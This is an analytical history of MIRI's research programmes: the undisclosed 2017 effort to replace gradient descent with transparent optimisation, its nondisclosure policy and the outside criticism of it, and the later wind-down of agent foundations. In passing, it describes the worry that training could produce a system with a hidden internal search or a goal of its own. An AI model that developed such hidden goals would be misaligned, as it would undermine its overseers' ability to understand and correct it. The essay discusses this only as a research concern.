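The judgement that the problems were too hard deserves more weight, but the evidence for it is limited too. Three people had promised to work on the agenda for at least a year, and the most senior of them on this subject spent much less time on it. She kept finding other questions more rewarding, which suggests that these were hard to make progress on. It does not show what a sustained effort would have achieved, still less what researchers more inclined to experiment might have done. The agenda paper had proposed a suitable experiment for mild optimisation, which was to build video games with exploitable bugs and look for training methods that produce high scores without using the bugs. MIRI learned that its usual way of working, in which a theorist searches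 for a clean formal statement, did not get far on these eight problems in about a year.

### Reception and later work

An outside reviewer of the field saw the same pattern in MIRI's publications. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, the reviewer recalled thinking that the 2016 move towards machine learning was a mistake, but found from the published research that MIRI had changed direction less than expected. Most of the output was still agent foundations, which the reviewer welcomed because few people outside MIRI would have produced it.

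In 2017 Taylor still recommended the paper to people new to AI safety, as a useful list of problems and a style of thinking about them. She suggested that newcomers from machine learning read it alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Christiano's work. But she had lost some faith in research agendas in general. She thought that each one she knew of either included problems that seemed impossible or ignored large parts of the subject, and she expected any solution to come from perspectives nobody yet had.

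Work on several of the eight problems never depended on MIRI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers side effects, the supervision of systems that are hard to monitor, and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, all of which overlap with MIRI's list. Researchers also extended quantilization by using recorded human demonstrations as the trusted range. The system ranks the demonstrations by the stated goal and imitates only the best of them. Nayebi worked on the shutdown problem in 2026, nearly ten years after MIRI put it on a list for machine learning researchers.

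## The undisclosed research directions begun in 2017

In April 2017, while the machine learning agenda was losing momentum, MIRI's leaders put their main effort into new safety research that was still very preliminary. MIRI announced that it would spend the year on this work and keep it private at least until late 2017. It continued its agent foundations research in public.

### Shorter timelines

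MIRI made the plan after its researchers had, on average, come to think AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. They disagreed about the date, and collectively still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed at AGI.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had also impressed MIRI's researchers. Within a few months it went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. They found this more striking because they did not think AlphaGo contained a large new idea. If existing techniques met so few obstacles in Go once they had enough computing power, matching people at other tasks might take fewer breakthroughs than MIRI had assumed.

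MIRI concluded that if AGI was close, the groups already leading the field would probably build it, so good relations with them mattered more. AGI would also be more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day, and this affected which lines of research could produce useful results in time. To make more time for research, Soares passed much of his administrative work to Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer.

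At this stage, MIRI kept the new work private because its researchers did not know whether it would also help people build AGI, and a result that brought AGI closer would leave less time for alignment. Privacy also meant they would not have to weigh this risk for every new result. MIRI mentioned the time it takes to write papers, but thought writing them was often worth the time. It planned to decide in the autumn how much effort the private work deserved and whether to make some of it public.

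### Why look beyond gradient descent

MIRI's new research did not obviously suit its new forecast. MIRI now thought it more likely that AGI would resemble present-day machine learning, yet by November 2018 it was describing a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure most of that machine learning depends on. Meanwhile, it let lapse the agenda that had assumed AGI would look like machine learning.

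MIRI (2017) gave the best explanation of the new research directions in its fundraising post at the end of that year, which reasoned backwards from a good outcome. Humanity would need a stable period to decide its long-term future without haste. Someone would first have to end the danger from AGI, most likely with an AGI limited to a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. Its developers would need a large enough lead to spend time on safety, and a detailed understanding of how the system worked. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after the fact without delays of several years, so leading developers would have to steer early towards designs that were easier to understand. On this reasoning, finding a better approach became more urgent the more likely gradient descent was to produce AGI.

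The plan was coherent, but someone would still have had to persuade the leading developers to switch to MIRI's approach. MIRI was not trying to match existing methods for speed or ease of use, so a laboratory would have had to adopt a slower method because it was safer. If AGI was near, there would be little time to switch, and MIRI could at most hope that its understanding would carry over to the systems other people were building.

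The new directions were best suited to a world in which AGI came late enough for a new method to mature, which MIRI had judged less likely in April 2017. MIRI partly conceded this problem in November 2018. It wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of its work would come from applying that work directly to deep learning systems, but that it was not particularly focused on such systems. It added in a footnote that the easiest way to build an AGI that people could align might be to use descendants of gradient descent.

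### The three themes

The November 2018 update is the fullest public account of the research, which grew out of separate ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier, when nobody at MIRI knew whether her intuitions would prove right. At least one of the directions drew heavily on approaches Soares had considered in 2015. MIRI named three high-level themes.

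One direction was a search for entirely new low-level foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align. MIRI admitted that there were many shallow or foolish ways to attempt this, but thought its own approach had a chance.

Another direction was to find parts of thinking that could be made very transparent. Older AI, which researchers call "good old-fashioned AI", used explicit symbols and rules that programmers wrote by hand. People can read these programs, but they do badly at tasks such as recognising a face. Neural networks do much better, but they store information as patterns of numbers that nobody can easily read. MIRI wanted some of the readability of the older programs without going back to their methods.

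For its remaining theme, MIRI wanted to run experiments on specific alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had previously put into a computer environment. It did not name the problems.

MIRI presented the new directions as the same kind of research as before, done from new angles, and said that anyone unexcited by logical inductors or functional decision theory would probably not care for the new work either. But the method had changed, and MIRI's researchers were now building software to test their intuitions, along with infrastructure for testing them quickly. They wrote much of the software in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and often thought about it in terms of type theory.

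A function's type describes what it takes in and returns. If the type is "list of numbers to number", a program that gives the function a sentence will not compile. Haskell's types also record whether a function can affect anything outside itself. A function whose type is simply "number to number" cannot ordinarily send an email or delete a file, and a programmer can know this without reading the rest of its code. In richer type systems, a type can express a mathematical claim, such as that a function always returns its list in sorted order, and a program of that type is also a proof of the claim.

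This understandably appealed to people who wanted to reason about what a system could do before running it. MIRI said only that its approaches shared a focus on using abstract theory to reason coherently about the systems it built. It told engineers that they would get definite feedback, such as whether their code passed the type checker or whether they had found a proof. That was an improvement on agent foundations, where researchers often had to rely on taste. But such feedback shows only that a program meets its specification, and much of the alignment problem is that nobody knows what the specification should be.

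### Engineers and ambitions

MIRI claimed that it could now turn engineers' time into research progress. Until then, the only way it knew to speed up its work was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician whose taste in problems was extremely close to its own. It thought the new work made it clearer what to do next, so it could relax the requirement for shared taste somewhat. Applicants needed the ability of a very good Google programmer, but no doctorate, machine learning background or research experience.

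Some at MIRI hoped the work might eventually open ways of attacking "the entire list of basic alignment issues". A footnote limited the list to what is needed for an AGI that performs limited tasks, leaving out the harder aim of an independent system that acts on human values. Even so, this was a much larger hope than MIRI had expressed for its earlier agendas. MIRI also said that nobody there expected the research to fail soon, but two years later it announced that the directions had largely failed.

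MIRI called the research "blue sky" and expected most outsiders to see it as being of academic interest only. It said its new optimisation algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

### What a transparent optimiser would have to do

An example of gradient descent helps explain the search for new foundations. Suppose a program predicts a price by multiplying a quantity by one adjustable number, w, which starts at 1. For a quantity of 3, the correct price is 6 but the program predicts 3, so its squared error is 9. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (3w − 6) × 3, or −18, so raising w will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent raises w by 0.9 to 1.9. The prediction is now 5.7 and the error 0.09, and a few more steps bring w very close to 2.

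Anyone can see that this program has learned a price of 2 per unit. A large neural network has millions or billions of such numbers. Gradient descent adjusts them all in the same way, and nobody chooses what any of them stands for. It needs only a measure of error and the slope of that error, which is why it works on so many different tasks and why it produces systems that their makers do not understand.

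MIRI wanted a replacement for gradient descent that would apply broadly for some of the same reasons that gradient descent does. This rules out any method that needs a person to work out each task by hand.

The method of building an AGI would also have to let its developers say what each part of the finished system was doing. In its 2017 fundraising post, MIRI compares this with secure software, whose designers can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. The developers of an AGI would have to state and check every assumption behind their account, and change the system only in ways that kept the account true. Ordinary training does not meet that last condition, because each step changes a great many parameters at once, whether or not anyone can still explain the result.

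The hardest requirement concerns hidden searches. MIRI feared that training might produce a system with an internal process that searched for ways to reach its own goal, as evolution had produced people who pursue theirs. One question it offered prospective staff was whether there is a "loophole-free" way to put an upper limit on the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser. If a program learned to plan delivery routes, for example, its makers would know from such a limit how much searching any part of it could be doing. The limit would have to hold even if the search looked like something else.

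Generality and readability are in tension. In a comment on the update, under Bensinger's (2018) post *On MIRI's new research directions*, Charlie Steiner doubted that any choice of model could make cat recognition simple, because the task is complicated. He suggested that one might hide the complexity by building a system from small units, each about the size of a human thought, that are reused many times and have few connections between them. But he also pointed out that one very successful kind of network works well because its designers stopped expecting each neuron to stand for such a unit. Steiner was guessing from outside MIRI, and outsiders cannot tell how close he came to its approach.

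Another commenter, John Maxwell, thought MIRI's vocabulary was part of its trouble. In machine learning, optimisation usually means finding the lowest or highest point of a function, as gradient descent does. MIRI also used the word for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and often used quite different algorithms. This is a fair challenge to the idea of a single foundation for optimisation, but MIRI was concerned that optimisation of the first kind can produce a system that does the second.

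### What has come out since

Very little about this research has been made public. Buck Shlegeris, a computer scientist at MIRI who also helped with recruiting, wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that his technical work was mostly on the undisclosed research and involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things. This agrees with the 2018 update and adds almost nothing to it. The hiring of Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, in November 2018 is also consistent with the update.

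In a 2021 comment on what the work was ultimately for, Soares described his best concrete idea as aligning an AGI just well enough for it to do limited science and engineering safely. It might then design nanotechnology capable of, for example, copying a human mind into a computer. He did not have much confidence in this plan, and he thought concrete plans were useful for reasons other than their chance of working. The comment helps to explain why MIRI was content with an AGI for limited tasks, but it gives no details of the software.

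MIRI's public accounts do not show which optimisation algorithms its researchers tried, or whether any of those algorithms learned to do something that a simple existing method could not. MIRI has not said which alignment problems it put into its computer environments or what happened there. It is also unknown whether its researchers found anything dangerous enough to justify the secrecy. The only specific result MIRI reported from this period was Soares's solution to the original tiling problem, which belonged to the older agenda.

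### The nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", for which it gave five reasons. Most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. The policy covered most of MIRI's research, whereas the 2017 plan had covered one exploratory programme.

MIRI kept this research private partly because it was in a hurry. It thought AGI was a likely cause of catastrophe and wanted to reduce the danger as quickly as it could. It also thought that sharing half-formed ideas did little good. It compared them to the hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Practical scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations.

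The comparison with Faraday and Maxwell supports sharing research at least as well as it supports withholding it. By MIRI's account, Maxwell found the mathematics by reading Faraday's work. Someone with different skills had to be able to see Faraday's half-formed ideas, even though Faraday did not have to persuade the public of them.

MIRI's third reason was that its researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to explain themselves to a wide audience. In April 2017 it had thought that writing was usually worth the effort. Now it was encouraging staff to treat exposition as secondary, and Soares was spending little time on papers himself. MIRI noted that early scientific work has often come from isolated people, and that many start-up founders find it helpful to work in secret. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's post, found this persuasive and quoted the mathematician Alexander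 Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone after the war had given him confidence in his own judgement.

The fourth reason was the danger that better understanding would help people build AGI as well as align it. MIRI explained this with two examples. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. For example, it calculates that the square root of something between 3.9 and 4.1 lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. This guards against hidden errors but makes no calculation faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Researchers did, however, rely on probability theory to develop machine learning that can recognise a cat, although nobody can do that with probability theory alone.

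MIRI did not know which of the two its own theory would resemble. It thought the consequences of a basic insight might take five or ten years to appear, which was a reason for long delays before publication. The risk would be smaller if AGI was close, because people would have less time to build on the ideas. But MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

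According to MIRI, researchers who knew about this danger also tended to avoid having certain ideas. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everybody understood that nothing would be shared outside the group without a lengthy process. MIRI's last reason, which followed from this, was that researchers should examine worries about an idea, even ones that prove silly, before publishing it rather than before mentioning it to a colleague.

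These reasons are compatible, since an idea can be useless to other people today and dangerous in ten years. Together, though, they leave very little that could count against the policy, because MIRI could withhold an idea as not worth sharing if it seemed useless and as too risky if it seemed powerful. The evidence that secrecy improved the research was the researchers' own reports of how it felt. One argument for the policy that does not depend on such reports is that by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to learn how to keep it.

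### Costs and outside reaction

MIRI expected the policy to have significant drawbacks. It would be harder to attract and judge new researchers, and to raise money from donors who could not see the work. MIRI would also lose outside feedback and any help its insights might give to people elsewhere, and keeping secrets would be a social and practical burden. It intended to reduce the damage to recruitment, was not very worried about failing to help other researchers, and expected to bear the rest in full. The drawbacks had kept it from adopting such a policy years earlier, but by 2018 it had more money and thought that outreach was better left to others.

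Readers who replied to Bensinger's post were mostly sympathetic. Pace thought the policy sensible for a group concerned only with research progress, but very bad for building a field. David Manheim recognised the same problem in biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea. He agreed that having to separate what one thinks from what one says is a real drawback.

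Others objected to the effect of secrecy on researchers outside MIRI, which MIRI had said did not much concern it. Donald Hobson argued that many of those who would eventually make the breakthroughs were still students, who prepare by reading what MIRI has already published. He suggested that MIRI put even rough notes online once it was confident they were safe. A doctoral student using the name TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on limiting the impact of AI systems and was frustrated that he might repeat work MIRI had already done in secret.

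MIRI's nondisclosure policy also troubled the anonymous reviewer who assesses AI safety groups for donors every year. The reviewer had welcomed MIRI's agent foundations papers but found the policy very awkward. Charities should not have to publish dangerous ideas just to win money, in the reviewer's view, but donors who give to anyone claiming to do important secret work invite abuse. A group might also keep silent because it has produced nothing worth publishing, because its members enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or because it is doing something wrong. The reviewer recalled that MIRI had withheld a result as early as 2010 and never released it, and thought that perhaps nobody there remembered it any longer.

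One remedy would be for large donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but the reviewer had not heard of MIRI arranging this. A year later the reviewer's opinion had hardly changed. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent enough that they probably believed in what they were doing, but many talented, isolated teams have spent years on something pointless. The reviewer also thought that secrecy had probably made an existing weakness worse. Two academic philosophers had recently criticised functional decision theory. The reviewer thought their main objections were mistaken, but was convinced by their argument that MIRI had misunderstood some of the academic work it was attacking.

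One commenter, replying to the reviewer, was not troubled by the lack of evidence. The commenter did not worry about abuse and expected that MIRI's researchers were working much as before, with more direction and focus. But a researcher who had MIRI funding and was not directly affected by the policy thought it fair to judge alignment groups only by what they publish. This researcher avoided lines of work that seemed likely to increase risk and published nearly everything else.

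The suspicion of wrongdoing has little support. The possibility that MIRI was producing little of value was much harder to dismiss, and under its nondisclosure policy MIRI withheld most of the evidence that could have settled the question.

### Secrecy inside MIRI

Taylor, who had left in 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021) that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many researchers had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and others were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because a researcher who declined to answer would reveal that there was a secret. Researchers were instead to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar interests in touch with each other.

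Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a post about when AI would arrive, arguing that serious discussion of the subject might make AI arrive sooner. She found it hard to say anything critical because the limits on what she could discuss were also hard to discuss.

Her account describes 2017, and MIRI may have relaxed the internal rules before it announced the general policy in November 2018. If it did not, the rules undermined one of the policy's main intended advantages, which was that staff could share ideas freely with each other and worry about the consequences later. A researcher who is not allowed to ask what a colleague is working on gains little from this, and cannot easily notice that the colleague's project has stalled.

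Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, and he praised her contributions, including the quantilizer. But he recognised some of the conversations she described and felt she had misunderstood him. His main example was the plan involving nanotechnology, where Taylor had written that he often spoke of what "we" must do. He said he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He did not dispute the rule against asking about colleagues' projects.

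Much of the argument that followed was about the cause of Taylor's severe mental breakdown in October 2017 rather than the secrecy rules. By her account, she had spent more than a year before it being encouraged to think that writing a blog post could help to destroy the world. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that her post left out the influence of a circle of people outside MIRI, which he considered the real cause. Readers largely sided with him. Taylor noted in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, that her original post had fallen from a score of over 200 to 61, while his comment had reached 382. The exchange cannot settle the cause of her illness, and it does not affect her evidence about the secrecy rules, which is specific and which Soares had an opportunity to correct.

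In the same discussion, another participant defended MIRI against the charge that it was really an advocacy group, citing as proof that it had said basically nothing for four years. Another researcher who had worked at MIRI later wrote that some research ought to be secret, but that their experience there had left them somewhat burned out on secret research.

### Growth in staff and spending

MIRI grew while keeping this research secret. It had earlier aimed to raise its budget slowly to $3–4 million and stay there, with 13 to 17 researchers. At the end of 2017 it planned to pass that level much sooner by roughly doubling its research staff over two years. The first engineers it hired were Jesse Liptrap, who had worked on Google's Knowledge Graph for four years, and Nick Tarleton, who had been lead architect at a search start-up.

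The plan depended on MIRI's claim that good engineers could now speed up its research. MIRI (2018) reported that its research staff had grown by two people by November 2018, against a target of about ten for 2018 and 2019, which it still thought possible but ambitious. It was running workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, partly to find recruits, and giving programmers grants to retrain in AI safety. This suggests that people who met its standard were scarcer than the new, broader requirements had implied.

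MIRI had less trouble raising money. Its 2017 fundraiser brought in $2.5 million from 358 donors, and by 25 November 2018, days after announcing the policy, it had raised about $4.3 million for the year. MIRI spent more than it had forecast every year except 2017, when staff left and it spent less.

| Year | Forecast | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.25 million | just under $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | about $3.75 million |
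| 2019 | $3.5 million, later raised to $4.8 million | about $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | over $7.4 million |

The 2018 and 2019 forecasts left out some items, such as the cost of moving to larger offices, and in November 2018 MIRI still expected to spend only about $3.5 million that year. It explained that generous donations in 2017 had allowed it to recruit more widely than planned. Even allowing for this, its spending rose to about three and a half times the 2017 level over three years, while outsiders could see less and less of what it was paying for. At the end of 2019 it had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly 16 months at its planned 2020 spending rate.

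## How the 2017 directions came to be judged a failure

MIRI published three assessments of the 2017 directions between November 2018 and December 2020. Because outsiders could not see the research, what they know about how it ended comes mostly from these assessments and from what MIRI's staff have said since.

### Confidence in 2018

In November 2018 MIRI wrote that none of its staff expected the research to die soon. The work had kept opening lines of inquiry that excited its researchers, and strands that had looked unrelated had turned out to connect.

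Mathematicians often judge a subject by signs like these, but a line of research can keep raising interesting questions without answering the ones it began with. MIRI's researchers said they had long-term models of which early achievements would indicate progress. They did not publish those models, so outsiders could not tell which achievements, if missing, would count against the work.

### Steady progress in 2019

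A year later, MIRI (2019) asked donors for $1 million and reported that Soares had found progress slower than he expected. He still had a sense of "steady progress", by which he meant feeling less confused each week. He and his colleagues would get stuck, think about the problem for hours, and then realise that they had been thinking about something wrongly. His example was noticing that order theory was the right tool for three problems that had seemed quite different.

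Order theory is the mathematics of ranking things when some pairs have no ranking. When building a house, for example, the foundations come before the walls and the walls before the roof, but the plumbing and the wiring can go in either order. Soares did not name the three problems. Finding that several problems share a structure can be valuable, because one method may then solve them all, but it does not solve any of them, so a researcher could have many such insights and still have no concrete result.

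Soares hoped that enough of this work would give MIRI a base from which to get results on the main obstacles to alignment, and he expected such results "reasonably soon". He was disappointed at how long he had spent clearing up his own confusion, and had expected the exciting results sooner. But he noted that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and he still believed MIRI was on a productive track. MIRI thought it likely, though far from guaranteed, that things would go well over the next few years.

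MIRI therefore went on hiring. It had added eight research staff in the two years since it set its target of about ten, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the team to 20. It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021 and to run ten workshops in 2020, up from eight. The recruits included Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, who planned to work on the hidden goals that training might give a system, so not all of the growth went into the 2017 directions.

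MIRI still expected more researchers to bring faster progress, as it had argued in 2018 when it set out to hire engineers. The evidence so far was not encouraging, since the team had doubled while the work fell behind Soares's expectations. But new staff take time to become useful, and a year or two was probably too short to test the claim.

### What changed in twelve months

In December 2020 MIRI (2020) announced that it had made limited progress that year on the research its leaders had been most excited about. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". In its newsletter, MIRI said more mildly that it had made less concrete progress than expected and had decided to scale the work back.

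MIRI had not run short of money. Its 2019 fundraiser missed its target, raising $601,120 from more than 250 donors, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). But in 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors, and it decided it did not need a formal fundraiser that winter. It spent $7.7 million in 2020, its highest yearly spending between 2019 and 2023, according to MIRI (2024).

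In March 2020, because of the pandemic, MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked in groups. They reported shorter feedback cycles, more effort on experiments that bore on the most important questions, and more changes of direction as a result. MIRI described the shift away from the 2017 directions as the biggest of these changes.

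By this account, the pandemic helped MIRI reach its verdict but did not cause the failure. MIRI did not say what the experiments were or what they found, so outsiders cannot tell whether one exposed a serious problem or several gave weak results. The account also reflects badly on MIRI's earlier way of working. MIRI had adopted its nondisclosure policy partly to give researchers the best conditions for thinking, yet they became quicker to abandon a failing line of work only when the pandemic forced them to live together in the countryside.

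MIRI had also gone another year without the results it was waiting for. In 2019 Soares could still reasonably expect them soon, but by the end of 2020 he had been waiting longer than he had originally planned. MIRI wrote that its senior staff had become more pessimistic after "pushing more" on the work. It did not mention any advance elsewhere in AI as a reason for its decision.

### What Soares meant by failure

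Soares wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent had largely failed "in the sense that" neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was reporting their expectations, and did not claim to have shown that such an alternative was impossible or to have built a system that failed a test. He also did not give the opinion of Fallenstein, whose ideas had helped to start the research.

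Part of his reason was that he thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. This helps to explain how he could report steady progress in one year and failure in the next. Suppose a project needs 20 steps and its researchers complete one a year. They are making steady progress, and they should carry on if they have 30 years but look for something else if they have 15. Their verdict can change without the research going any worse if they come to think that more steps are needed or fewer years remain.

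Soares did not say which of these he had revised. In April 2017 MIRI still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would build AGI by 2035. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 chat, opens with a quotation in which Soares put the probability of AGI by 2070 at about 85 per cent. He thought it quite plausible that AI had already come further since 1970 than it still had to go. But someone could hold that view and expect AGI in ten years or in forty. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, half expected AGI within about nine years, but ChatGPT had come out by then, and the poll does not show what anyone believed in 2020.

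The argument from speed also depends on having something better to do. Soares thought that researchers working to a deadline should drop slow work and switch to projects with a real chance of producing the first AGI on foundations that people could align. MIRI had no such project ready. In the same statement, Soares described its leaders as regrouping and searching for plans, and they remained pessimistic about most proposals made elsewhere. They could hardly search properly while the old project took up most of their time, but they were giving up a slow approach without knowing what would replace it.

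### The three possible causes

Soares was uncertain whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. If MIRI carried out the work badly, another group could succeed with the same ideas. If the subject was too difficult, another group would probably get stuck in much the same way unless it had more time or better people. If the theory was flawed, nobody should repeat the attempt, and MIRI could help most by explaining the flaw.

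MIRI published none of the details that would help outsiders decide between these causes. It feared helping people build AGI, which would still be a reason to withhold any parts of the work that succeeded, but showing publicly that an approach does not work seems much safer. Because MIRI did not do this, other researchers who wanted an alternative to gradient descent had to start without knowing what it had tried.

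Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. They thought the projects might recover if researchers corrected mistakes in how they had approached the work. This suggests poor execution more than a flawed theory as the explanation for the failure, though Soares did not commit himself to either. Soares and Yudkowsky were unwilling to spend their own time on a rescue because it would take time from the search for a better plan.

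Some staff left MIRI because it was moving away from the work they were particularly suited to, others tried to save the 2017 research, and the rest moved to different experiments. MIRI did not say who or how many were in each group. In its later account of 2021 and 2022, MIRI listed small-scale support for the 2017 research among its activities, so the attempts to save it lasted for some time, but MIRI did not report that they succeeded.

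In December 2020 MIRI was considering whether to house a variety of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or reuse ideas from the 2017 directions in a different form. In 2022 a MIRI staff member wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares still knew of no research direction promising enough to focus their own time on or to make MIRI's main work.

### Agent foundations after 2020

Some readers thought that MIRI had given up agent foundations in December 2020. One of them had used the phrase for any research into the basic nature of agents, which would include the 2017 directions. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back only the newer work and was still pursuing its 2014 agenda and that agenda's successor, embedded agency.

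Research on these subjects had continued throughout. In 2019 Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper on subsystem alignment, which concerns the danger that training may give a system a hidden goal of its own. Garrabrant thought it as important as "Embedded Agency" in explaining the main difficulties, and MIRI was pleased with the research that followed elsewhere. In 2020 MIRI chose two other projects as its most interesting public work of the year, though it warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

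One of them was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, which does not assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment. A Cartesian frame over a set W of complete possible worlds consists of a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a rule that assigns a world in W to each combination of an element of A and an element of E.

Suppose a watchman can lock a gate or leave it open, and a burglar may or may not come.

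| | A burglar comes | No burglar comes |
|---|---|---|
| The watchman locks the gate | Gate locked, no theft | Gate locked, no theft, quiet night |
| The watchman leaves it open | Gate open, theft | Gate open, no theft |

An agent can ensure a fact if one of its options makes the fact true whatever the environment does. The watchman can ensure that there is no theft by locking the gate, but he cannot ensure that there is one, because the burglar may stay at home. An agent controls a fact if it can ensure the fact and can also ensure its opposite, so the watchman controls whether the gate is locked but not whether there is a theft.

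Observation has a similar definition. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option equivalent to following the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. The watchman in the table cannot observe whether a burglar comes, because he has no option such as "lock the gate only if a burglar comes". Adding that option and its reverse as two more rows would let him observe it.

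It follows that an agent cannot both control and observe the same fact. Suppose the watchman could both control and observe whether the gate is locked. Because he controls it, he has one option that ensures the gate is locked and another that ensures it is open. Because he observes it, he also has an option that matches "leave open" in worlds where the gate is locked and "lock" in worlds where it is open. If he took that option, the gate would have to be open if it were locked and locked if it were open, so no such option can exist.

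Garrabrant's framework bears on puzzles in decision theory about agents that act on predictions or proofs about their own actions, and so seem to know what they will do before they have decided. Whether something is a choice or an observation depends on how one divides the world into agent and environment. The same is true of an agent's parts. If two watchmen work together, each is a subagent of the pair, and each one's environment includes the other. Garrabrant's definitions let researchers state such relations precisely, but they do not show how to build anything.

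The other project was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Appel. It is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered, a problem that had also complicated the machine learning agenda's work on ambiguity. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis gives a definite probability to everything the agent might observe, and an agent smaller than its world can't get all of these probabilities right. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis leave some things open by using a set of probability distributions. The agent judges a plan by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

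Suppose an agent knows only that a wheel stops on red at least 30 per cent of the time. A ticket that pays $1 for red is worth at least 30 cents on average, but a ticket that pays $1 for any other colour may be worth nothing, because the wheel might always stop on red. If the agent can choose either ticket, it therefore takes red. It can then expect at least 30 cents a spin if its one belief about the wheel is true, however complicated the wheel's behaviour is otherwise. This method can be too cautious. If the wheel stops on red exactly 30 per cent of the time, the agent has turned down a ticket worth 70 cents.

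Demski also continued the agenda that year. He thought his most substantial result was an argument against causal decision theory, which judges actions only by what they cause. The argument concerned "Dutch books", sets of bets that a person accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Researchers were also still working out the consequences of logical induction, MIRI's best result, four years later. Another of Demski's essays explained how it should change people's idea of rational belief.

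### The end of the team

MIRI kept employing agent foundations researchers for three and a half years after its 2020 announcement, though on a smaller scale. It spent $5.4 million in 2022, about 30 per cent less than in 2020, and attributed part of its reduced need for money to "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021 and 2022. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority had become public communication and policy change, because it thought a solution to alignment increasingly unlikely to come in time, but it still supported several technical research programmes.

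Two months later, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team within MIRI, but as AI advanced quickly, they became more pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI praised the team's research as a real attempt at one of the most important problems people face.

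MIRI's leaders had considered redirecting the team to other work, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding and with MIRI handling its administration, as MIRI did for the research group AI Impacts. They decided that a separation made more sense. A reader asked why MIRI would refuse even this arrangement, since a pause in AI development would be meant to give such research more time. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee thought it was good that the work existed.

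Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working for an organisation that had lost hope in them. He was helping them find a legal and financial home, but the team had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or a shared agenda.

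MIRI described the separation as a parting of ways, but Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that discussions of the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had been out of work for more than a month, had no grant yet, and had opened an account where readers could fund him directly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly the same research.

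Demski's main project remained tiling agents, which MIRI had begun more than ten years earlier. He now defined it as asking when an agent that can modify itself will preserve particular properties, such as those that make it safe. He wanted to know when one AI system would trust another to preserve such properties, and when people could justifiably trust an AI. A reader asked whether tiling meant making accurate copies, and Demski answered that a successor could differ in almost everything except those properties.

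The 2014 programme continued after MIRI stopped supporting it. In 2024 MIRI's leaders said they had ended their support because the work was too slow for the time they thought was left, which was much the same as their reason for abandoning the 2017 directions. But they did not describe agent foundations as a failure, and the team had published results that other people could use.

### Later explanations

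MIRI's staff have mostly attributed their disappointment to a lack of time. In the 2022 exchange, the MIRI employee wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares believed their past work was producing results, but too slowly to affect whether humanity survived. This was the employee's impression of their views, which neither man had checked, and it covered all of MIRI's research, so it is limited evidence of what went wrong with the 2017 directions in particular.

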